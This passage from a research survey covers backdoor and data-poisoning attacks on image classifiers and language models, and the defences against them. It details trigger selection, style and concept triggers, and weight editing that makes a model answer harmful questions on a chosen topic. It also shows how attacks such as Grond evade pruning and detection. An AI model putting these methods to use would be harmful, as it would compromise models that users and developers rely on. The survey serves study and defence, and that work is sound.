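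For each image x, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between E(x) and E(T(x)), where E is a pretrained feature extractor and T adds the trigger. A high similarity means the trigger barely changes the image's features. The network receives two nearly identical inputs with different labels and has to learn the trigger to tell them apart. But the images with the highest similarity scores also tend to resemble one another, and poisoning only those worked less well than choosing images at random. Li and colleagues therefore keep ten times as many high-similarity images as they need and choose randomly among them.

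On CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 0.5% or 1%, this selection method raised attack success by an average of 4.4 to 8.0 percentage points compared with random selection, depending on the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains were 5.4 to 9.4 points. The extractor in these tests was a ResNet-18 that the researchers had trained on the same dataset as the victim's model, so the attacker still had to train a network. They report that a public extractor trained on ImageNet also improved attack success considerably.

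*Diversity Matters*, which shares six authors with *Checkerboard*, tests the similarity method with a public encoder, DINOv3, and proposes an alternative. For a budget of B poisoned images, the attacker uses the encoder's features to divide all images outside the target class into B clusters, then poisons the image closest to the centre of each cluster and gives it the target label. The choice of images does not depend on the trigger and is meant to make the few poisoned images represent the whole dataset. The table gives attack success averaged over five runs.

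| Dataset and trigger | Poisoning rate | Random | Similarity | Clusters | Gain of clusters over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.04% | 81.22% | 85.69% | 98.32% | 17.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 0.04% | 87.30% | 93.66% | 96.40% | 9.1 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 0.15% | 83.79% | 83.37% | 93.81% | 10.0 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, blend | 0.10% | 93.25% | 93.94% | 98.19% | 4.9 points |
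| Imagenette, patch | 0.25% | 68.34% | 83.35% | 96.10% | 27.8 points |
| Imagenette, blend | 1.00% | 86.31% | 89.48% | 94.97% | 8.7 points |

With the public encoder, the similarity method gained almost nothing on Tiny ImageNet and did slightly worse than random selection for the patch. Clustering helped in every case. The gain for the patch was large on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, partly because random selection was erratic there, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs.

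In further tests on CIFAR-10 with the patch, clustering beat a random selection with the same number of images from each class by 10.96 points, so the mix of classes doesn't explain the gain. It also beat a random choice of one image per cluster by 7.40 points, which suggests that typical images work better than unusual ones. The choice of encoder mattered little, since five public encoders all gave average success rates of at least 95.5%.

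These methods choose images from other classes, which the attacker then relabels. In *Wicked Oddities* (ICLR 2025), the attacker supplies data only for the target class and must leave the labels correct. Li and colleagues describe an earlier clean-label method that picks the images hardest to classify, so that the network is more likely to rely on the trigger. The Checkerboard attacker is also limited to the target class but picks images at random. The attack needs 40% of the class on IN-100. Better selection might reduce that share, though Yang and colleagues report no such test.

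### Whether these are feature-space attacks

The DFST paper's only criterion for a feature-space attack is that the pixel change varies with the image. By that definition, SFIBA is a feature-space attack and Checkerboard is not, because Checkerboard's change varies only where very dark or bright pixels are clipped. But neither attacker optimises anything against a network's internal representations. SFIBA's "features" come from fixed mathematical transforms, and Checkerboard's design is based on pixel statistics. The separability argument only gives a reason to expect that a network will learn the pattern.

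The selection methods use learned features only to decide which files to alter. The trigger is the same patch or blended picture used with random selection, and the attacker can apply it at test time without the encoder. These methods are therefore more accurately called input-space attacks with feature-based selection.

These designs also do not deliberately hide triggered inputs in the victim's representations. Yang and colleagues found that the features of their poisoned CIFAR-10 images largely overlapped with those of clean target-class images. This overlap is much less surprising than it would be in a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned images really do show the target class. It is weak evidence of where the network places triggered images of other classes.

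## Style and concept triggers in language models

An attacker can't adjust a language model's input as finely as an image classifier's. Gradients can be used to brighten a pixel slightly, but text is made of whole words, so gradients can only help the attacker choose which substitutions to try. But existing programs can change a sentence's structure or style, so an attacker can create triggers based on these features without access to the victim's model. Attackers have also used the subject of a text as the trigger, planting the backdoor either by poisoning data or by editing weights.

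### Sentence structure

The trigger in *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) is a sentence structure in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the main clause. The attacker uses a paraphrasing network to rewrite some of the training sentences in this structure while keeping roughly the same meaning. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The attacker discards clumsy paraphrases, gives the others the target label and mixes them with the ordinary data. Each sentence changes differently, so the attack meets the DFST paper's definition of a feature-space attack, although the attacker does not optimise anything against a network's internal representations.

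The attacker takes the 20 structures that the paraphraser handles best and picks the one rarest in the training set as the trigger. This requires the training data, or similar text, but no access to the victim's model. The victim can then train on the poisoned data with an ordinary loss.

Qi and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews, offensive language and news topics. They attacked an older recurrent network and BERT, a pretrained language model that developers adapt to their own tasks. In a third setting, which is not poison-only, the attacker supplied a poisoned BERT model and the victim retrained it on clean data. Attack success rates ranged from 91.5% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

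The poisoning rates were 20% in the first two settings and 30% in the third, far above those of most recent image attacks. For the film reviews, 20% is about 1,380 of 6,920 training sentences. Human annotators found very few of the 40 poisoned sentences mixed in with 160 ordinary ones, but they judged each sentence separately. The chosen structure made up 0.01% of the original reviews, about one sentence, so anyone who counted sentence structures would notice the change.

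The network may also have learned something other than the grammar. Qi and colleagues tried the attack with the most common structure, which already appeared in 32% of the training sentences, and it still succeeded 88.9% of the time. If this structure alone had been the trigger, the network would have labelled most ordinary negative reviews that had it as positive. About half the reviews are negative, so clean accuracy would have fallen by up to 14 points, but it was only 3.7 points lower than with the rarest structure. The network probably relied partly on other traces of the paraphraser, such as its vocabulary or recurring mistakes, much as the DFST classifier first learned to detect a purple cast.

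### Writing style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a program that rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. The attacker again gives the rewritten sentences the target label, but this attack involves more access than the one in *Hidden Killer*.

To choose a style, the attacker trains the victim model to distinguish rewritten sentences from originals, and keeps the style that the model distinguishes most accurately. On film reviews, BERT distinguished the biblical style with 94.69% accuracy, and a backdoor with that style succeeded 94.70% of the time. The figures for tweets were 78.43% and 72.30%. The selection step uses the victim's architecture, but the pretrained models in these tests are public, so an attacker could use a downloaded copy.

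The attacker also changes the training loss to

L = L_task + L_aux,

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss and L_aux is the loss of a small extra classifier. This classifier reads the model's internal representation and has to decide whether the sentence is poisoned. The added term has the opposite purpose to Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding, which makes clean and triggered inputs hard to tell apart. Here the attacker wants the network to separate them, because style is harder to learn than an inserted word.

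This change requires control over training but makes little difference. Against BERT on film reviews, poisoned data alone gave an attack success rate of 92.16%, compared with 94.70% with the change.

The table compares the two attacks on BERT when the victim does no further training. The sentence-structure attack used a poisoning rate of 20%. The researchers tuned the rate for the style attack but do not state it.

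| Task | Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Structure | 98.18% | 90.93% | 92.20% |
| Film reviews | Style | 94.70% | 88.58% | 91.71% |
| Offensive language | Structure | 99.19% | 82.54% | 82.88% |
| Hate speech | Style | 90.67% | 89.89% | 92.35% |
| News topics | Structure | 99.92% | 94.09% | 94.45% |
| News topics | Style | 97.64% | 90.76% | 91.23% |

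Some of the style attack's success may not come from the backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that style transfer can change a sentence's true label. If rewriting a negative review makes it positive, the model is right to label it positive.

Changes of style also fool models that have no backdoor. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues rewrote each film review in up to 50 ways, and for 91.47% of the reviews at least one rewrite fooled a clean BERT model. Human judges found that only 49.5% of a sample of these successful rewrites kept the original sentiment. A single biblical rewrite would fool a clean model less often than up to 50 attempts would. But with two classes, every error on a negative review counts as a success for the attacker, and neither 2021 paper's main results show how often a clean model makes that error on triggered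 sentences.

An attacker can also keep the labels correct. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) uses language models to write clean-label poisoned examples in a chosen style. According to the paper, distinctive styles, such as that of the Bible, may make more effective triggers but are easier to spot as outliers.

### Editing a concept into the weights

An attacker who has a trained model's weights can plant the same kind of trigger without poisoning its training data. *TrojText* (2023) does this using sentence structure as the trigger. The baseline attack it aims to improve on uses gradients to find the 500 most important weights in the last layer, then changes them by flipping bits in the computer's memory. The type of trigger therefore doesn't determine how much access the attacker needs.

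*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) edits the weights of a language model so that a concept, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. A request about that subject activates the backdoor whatever words it contains, and the model then answers harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. Anyone can write about the subject, so the attacker doesn't need a program to add the trigger, and ordinary users could activate the backdoor by accident.

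The edit relies on the way the model represents the subject internally. One layer of the model turns an activation vector k into Wk, where W is a matrix of weights. A simple edit of this kind replaces W with W + uvᵀ, so that the output becomes

Wk + (v · k)u.

If v points in a direction associated with the subject, v · k is large for texts about that subject and close to zero for most others. The vector u determines how the output changes. Because the trigger is a direction in the model's internal representations, this is a feature-space backdoor in a stronger sense than the attacks that use sentence structure and style as triggers.

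The attacker has to read the model's activations and overwrite its weights, so query access is not enough. They also need someone to adopt the edited model, as in DFST. But Grimes and colleagues report that editing a model takes very little data and computing power. Earlier editing attacks mostly linked single words to fixed outputs.

### Concepts in poisoned data

An attacker can plant a concept trigger through training data, without white-box access to the model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that insert a concept into ordinary texts and give those texts a chosen label, such as positive sentiment. One attack from 2020 rewrites sentences to include the concept "waitress". A model trained on these texts learns to associate the concept with the label.

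*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack on models that write text instead of choosing a label. The attacker poisons the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, so that the model gives the kind of answer the attacker wants whenever a user asks about a particular topic. The paper compares such "semantic" triggers with "syntactic" ones, which here are inserted words, not sentence structures like the one in *Hidden Killer*.

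*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) applies style triggers to large language models. *Hidden Killer* remains a standard test for defences. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses the same sentence structure and poisons 10% of the samples outside the target class. In a balanced two-class dataset, that would be 5% of all samples, a quarter of the rate in the original attack.

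It is unclear whether poisoning or weight editing works better for a concept trigger. *Backdooring Bias* compares different kinds of trigger, so it doesn't answer this question. A fair test would use the same model, concept and target behaviour for both attacks, followed by the same further training. Comparing only the number of examples would be misleading, because the attacker uses the examples for an edit only to calculate the weight change, while poisoned examples have to influence training that someone else runs.

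Poisoning has the advantage that it can reach models whose weights the attacker never sees. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains the model on data that a customer uploads. The method in *Concept-ROT* would not work there because it requires direct access to the weights.

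### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

In that study's main experiments, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, examined how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more data, so a fixed poisoning rate would require more poisoned documents. The researchers instead kept the number fixed, training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through each model's training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

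The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. At the standard ratio of training data to model size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

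The backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so these results don't mean that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

The trigger in all these experiments was a fixed string, so the study is evidence about how much poisoning an attack requires, not about feature-space triggers. Souly and colleagues mention that a trigger could instead be a feature of the writing, such as grammar shared by users from one socio-economic group, but did not test this.

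The number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant when the trigger is a style or a concept. An invented string almost never occurs in clean data, however large the dataset, but a style or subject does, and each ordinary example trains the model to behave normally when it appears. If one clean document in 10,000 has the chosen style, a million documents contain 100 such counterexamples and a billion contain 100,000. The attacker's 250 documents would outnumber the counterexamples in the smaller dataset but be vastly outnumbered in the larger one. *Hidden Killer* provides some support for this concern, since its attack worked less well with common sentence structures, but only a test at several dataset sizes could show how quickly the required number rises.

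## Detection and removal

A backdoor is of little use if the model's owner finds or removes it, so success on an undefended model isn't enough. An attacker who controls training can prepare for a defence in ways that someone who only contributes data can't. But in a 2025 comparison of 12 attacks, several of the easiest backdoors to remove came from attackers who controlled training.

### Examining the training data

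Two defences from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for poisoned images in a training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then compares the feature vectors of images that share a label.

Activation clustering divides these vectors into two groups. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes and relabels them as cats. These images then make up a third of those labelled "cat", and they usually form a group of their own. In a clean class, the division is more arbitrary and the groups tend to be similar in size.

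The spectral method finds the direction v in which the feature vectors of a class vary most. It gives each image the score

[v · (g(x) − ḡ)]²,

where ḡ is the average feature vector of the class, and removes the images with the highest scores. If a share p of the class is poisoned and the poison shifts features by a distance d, the shift adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in its direction. Suppose d is 5, the variance among clean images is 1 in that direction, and it is 2 in the direction where they vary most. With 10% poison, the variance along the shift is 3.25, so v points towards it. With 1% it is only 1.25, and the method looks in the wrong direction. An attack that needs very few images can therefore escape without hiding its features.

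Feature-space designs reduce the shift itself. Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding does this with a training penalty, but only in the attacker's own network. An attacker who supplies only data can weaken the shift by including triggered images with correct labels.

### Must triggered and clean inputs separate?

Both defences assume that a backdoor separates triggered from clean inputs in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for a diverse set of existing poisoning attacks in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, an earlier version of their paper on correctly labelled triggers. They then built two attacks that work without this separation, Adap-blend and Adap-patch. The correctly labelled images that reduce the separation also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by varying the trigger during training and using a stronger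 one at test time.

Xu and colleagues note that invisible triggers, such as input-specific patterns and WaNet's warp, can stand out more in the features than a visible patch. They suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger effect inside the network to succeed.

Tang and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to detect when the task the attacker wants the model to learn was closer to the ordinary one. For a trigger that never occurs naturally, their formula for the distance between the two tasks reduces to

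βP / (1 + βP),

where P is the probability that an ordinary input is one on which the backdoor works, and β is the weight the attacker gives to triggered inputs. With β = 0.1, a backdoor that works on nine of ten equally common classes has a distance of 0.083. One that works on a single class has a distance of 0.010. This favours source-specific attacks, which affect only chosen classes.

Confusion training, another kind of data filter, may find the poison even if poisoned and clean images have overlapping features. It adds clean images with random labels to the training data so that the network can't learn ordinary content. If the network still predicts an image's given label, the image probably contains a trigger. In tests by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, confusion training found 494 of 500 Adap-patch images and wrongly flagged 570 of 49,500 clean ones. With 0.3% poison,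 it found 86 of 150 and wrongly flagged 3,825 clean images.

### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse, one of the scanners that missed DFST, searches the finished model for an unusually small trigger. For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m and a pattern v that minimise

average of L(f((1 − m)x + mv), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over clean images x. The last term penalises large masks. If the masks for five classes have sizes 20, 60, 70, 75 and 80, the median is 70 and the median distance from it is 10. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is 50 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 3.4, which exceeds the usual threshold of 2.

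Defences that search for a small trigger patch miss a warp or change of style, because no small patch has the same effect unless the network has learned a simpler shortcut. Later defences search for more general triggers. FeatureRE looks for a pattern in the network's internal representation, and BTI-DBF trains a trigger generator.

In tests for *SoK* (2025), Abad and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse and two later detectors, Unicorn and BAN, to poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across several architectures but missed successful attacks with Narcissus, a poison-only attack.

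### Testing inputs at run time

STRIP (2019) checks images as they reach the deployed model. It blends each image with several clean ones and measures the average entropy of the predictions,

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. An ordinary stop sign blended with other pictures produces varied and uncertain predictions, so the entropy is high. A BadNets sticker often survives blending and keeps forcing the same class, so the entropy is low.

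Tang and colleagues group STRIP with Neural Cleanse because both examine a model's outputs, and both work best when the trigger overrides whatever else the image shows. WaNet defeats STRIP because STRIP blends the input with unwarped pictures, which disrupts the warp. A backdoor that activates only when the trigger appears with the content of a particular source class can also evade STRIP, since blending weakens that content. An attacker can create this kind of backdoor without controlling training, by adding correctly labelled triggered images from the other classes to the training data.

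### Traces in the weights

Other defences look for neurons or channels (the outputs of individual convolutional filters) that the backdoor relies on. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) adds noise to the weights to find neurons that easily activate the backdoor. CLP, which needs no images, uses the weights to calculate an upper limit on how strongly each channel can respond to a change in its input, and removes channels with unusually high limits.

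In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defences of all these kinds. To see which channels carried the backdoor, they measured each channel's trigger-activated change, the average of

‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(T(x))‖,

where aₖ is the output of channel k. Unlike DFST's search for compromised neurons, this also counts outputs that fall. Calculating it requires the trigger, so it is a research tool and not a practical defence.

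In each of the ten attacks examined this way, a few channels reacted much more strongly than the rest. Removing those channels erased the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. Attacks designed to make the trigger inconspicuous in the image or its features still left a concentrated trace in the weights.

The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 for some of these attacks and for Grond, which Xu and colleagues built in response. The figures after a defence are averages over four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods.

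| Attack | What the attacker controls | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend | Data | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| Adap-blend | Data | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| Narcissus | Data | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| WaNet | Training | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| SSDT (source-specific) | Training | 90.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| DFST | Training | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
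| DFBA | Finished weights | 100% | 5.0% | 54.6% |
| Grond | Training | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

Greater access did not by itself make a backdoor last longer. Narcissus outlasted all the earlier attacks that used control of training. However, every data-poisoning attack in this table used a poisoning rate of 5%. For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 images, or half the target class, whereas the original Narcissus attack used 25. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well Narcissus survives at the low poisoning rate that makes it attractive.

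Only the more effective defences against DFST, DFBA and SSDT reduce each attack's success rate to less than 10%. Xu and colleagues write that existing defences do this, but DFST still succeeded 93.8% of the time after fine-pruning, and DFBA succeeded 100% of the time after two of the fine-tuning methods.

The best single defence on CIFAR-10 was FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights. None of the 12 attacks had a success rate above 24% after it was applied. FT-SAM was less reliable on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where SSDT still succeeded 76.0% of the time and Narcissus 83.4%. The larger images may not be the only reason, because those tests also used a different architecture.

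### Training against the defence

Grond combines a faint noise pattern with control of training. The attacker optimises the noise on a substitute model, limits it to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, and adds it to target-class images without changing their labels. After each pass through the data, the attacker calculates the same limit that CLP uses, σₖ, for every channel. If

σₖ > mean(σ) + u · standard deviation(σ),

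where u is a fixed threshold, the attacker replaces that channel's weights with the average for its layer. Repeating this spreads the backdoor over many channels. Setting the weights to zero instead prevented training from converging.

In Grond, as in DFST's detoxification, the attacker runs something close to a defence and trains the model to withstand it. Grond's success against CLP is therefore unsurprising, but it also withstood defences that work differently. With a poisoning rate of only 0.5%, its average success rate was 86.6% after pruning and 84.8% after fine-tuning.

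Xu and colleagues also tested the same noise trigger without the weight adjustment. On an InceptionNeXt model, attack success after FT-SAM was 2.4% without the adjustment and 92.0% with it. Because the trigger is the same in both cases, this is stronger evidence for the value of training control than the comparison between different attacks. The adjustment also helped BadNets, Blend and Narcissus survive ANP, but WaNet gained little from it.

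Grond's trigger also makes the poisoned data harder to find. At a poisoning rate of 1%, confusion training found only 208 of 500 poisoned images and flagged 6,690 clean ones. The trigger imitates features of the target class, so the random labels used in confusion training disrupt what the network learns about the trigger as well as about ordinary content. Neural Cleanse flagged five of 20 Grond models at a poisoning rate of 5% and one of 20 at 0.5%.

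### Repairing the internal representation

More recent defences try to reverse the trigger's effect on the features. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate this effect without knowing the trigger. Their defender has the model's weights and a small set of clean images. For each class k, they look for the shortest vector s that satisfies

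(wₖ − wⱼ) · (g(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every clean image x and every other class j, where wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. Adding s to the features then moves every image into class k. With ten classes and 500 images there are 4,500 conditions, but only the most demanding image matters for each rival class, which leaves nine.

Suppose class k has one rival, class j, and wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4). Suppose also that, for the image needing the largest shift, the score for k minus the score for j is −10. The shortest shift s that raises this difference to zero is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. If the shortest shifts for the other classes have length 8, class k is probably the attacker's target. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give the true label even when s is added to the features.

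Iwahana and colleagues report that their defence removes backdoors better than existing ones on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Their inference that a trigger which barely changes an image must also change the features only slightly is open to question, because Xu and colleagues suggest that faint triggers need unusually strong features. Their other argument, that backdoor training moves the target class's boundary closer to clean images, doesn't depend on that inference. The search for one unusually short vector may fail if the attack shifts each class to the next, since every class is then a target.

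Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, leave the weights alone and correct each suspicious input as the model processes it. If the defender knows the trigger, the correction at a given layer is

b = average of [g(T(x)) − g(x)],

where g is the network up to that layer. Subtracting b from a triggered image's representation should restore its original class. With 100 pairs of images and the best layer for each attack, this brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in ten of 21 settings. The text of the paper claims more than half.

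The best layer varied with the attack. On CIFAR-10, the correction worked for BadNets from the first of the five layers tested. For WaNet, it restored 13% of labels at the first layer and 90% at the third. The input-aware attack had to be corrected at the last layer. A defender who examines only one layer could therefore miss a consistent shift in another.

In practice, the defender rarely knows the trigger, so FIRE estimates b by comparing inputs that another detector has flagged with clean images and with blurred or recoloured copies of the flagged inputs. It tries the layers in order and returns the first new label it obtains. By the tenth flagged input, accuracy on triggered images was between 42% and 89%, higher than with ZIP, a method that cleans the image itself, in all 21 settings. FIRE took about 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, compared with roughly 1.4 seconds or more for ZIP.

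Those results depend on the first detector. If it flags a clean image, FIRE may replace a correct label, because FIRE accepts the first change it can produce. The seven attacks in the main comparison include BadNets and WaNet but not DFST, Adap-blend or Grond. More examples didn't always help, as accuracy fell between the first and tenth inputs in three settings.

### Other triggers for a repaired model

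A defence may disable the known trigger but leave a backdoor that other triggers can activate. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad and colleagues applied two repair methods to CIFAR-10 models. BAN reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 9% and 21%, but newly optimised patterns still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, which trains the model to imitate the attention patterns of a clean one, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%. These results don't support the success rate above 90% after defences given in the paper's introduction.

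It is also unclear how many of the new patterns use the old backdoor, because Abad and colleagues do not report running such a search on clean models. They check whether the new patterns shift the features in the same direction as the original trigger, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The final layer's weights for the target class also point partly in this direction, so any pattern that raises the target's score will tend to move the features that way.

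An attacker needs gradients from the repaired model to use the new patterns, and needs the original trigger to estimate the direction. Someone who only poisoned the data would normally have the trigger but not the gradients, so the result is stronger evidence of a threat from attackers who can read the repaired model's weights than from those who can only poison data.

### How far to trust these tests

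The *SoK* review by Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of 183 defence papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on the full ImageNet-1K dataset. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were. A defence that removes a visible-patch backdoor from a small image classifier may therefore do little against a hidden feature-space trigger.

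Their own experiments, more than 3,000 in total, showed how much a defence's performance depends on the setting. Metasift, a data filter, reduced attack success on ImageNet-1K to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of about 66% to 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it left clean accuracy between 9% and 13%. Spectral signatures usually preserved much more accuracy on CIFAR-100, but attack success, averaged over attacks and architectures, was still 63.5% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

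Abad and colleagues used the defences' default settings, so better tuning might have improved some results. But a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has little guidance for tuning. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times, attack success varied considerably for more than half the defences.

Small differences in the study by Xu and colleagues warrant caution because its main results include no measure of variation. The large gap between DFST and Grond is less likely to be due to chance. But all four researchers behind Grond also worked on the review, so a test by another group would be more independent.

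### Retraining on clean data

Ordinary training on clean images doesn't directly penalise a backdoor, because the trigger never appears and the loss doesn't measure its effect. The backdoor weakens only if training changes weights that it depends on. The effects of fine-tuning without any special defence therefore varied widely in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

| Attack | Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning |
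|---|---|
| Blend | 99.6% |
| Adap-blend | 98.7% |
| Grond | 94.3% |
| Narcissus | 92.9% |
| BadNets | 44.0% |
| DFBA | 10.1% |
| DFST | 2.1% |
| WaNet | 1.0% |
| SSDT | 0.7% |

Three of the four most durable backdoors needed only poisoned data. The DFST result is surprising because its backdoor had survived adversarial training in tests by Cheng and colleagues. The two tests used different models and training procedures, so DFST's durability may depend on how the owner retrains the model.

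Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how much of the model the owner changes. Latent backdoors fail when the owner tunes the layers that hold them, but the *Poison-then-Hide* attacker prepares for changes to every layer.

An owner can remove an inherited backdoor by training a new model from scratch on clean data. For a poison-only attack, the owner must also find and remove the poisoned files, because training on them can plant the backdoor again even though the attacker has no contact with the new model.
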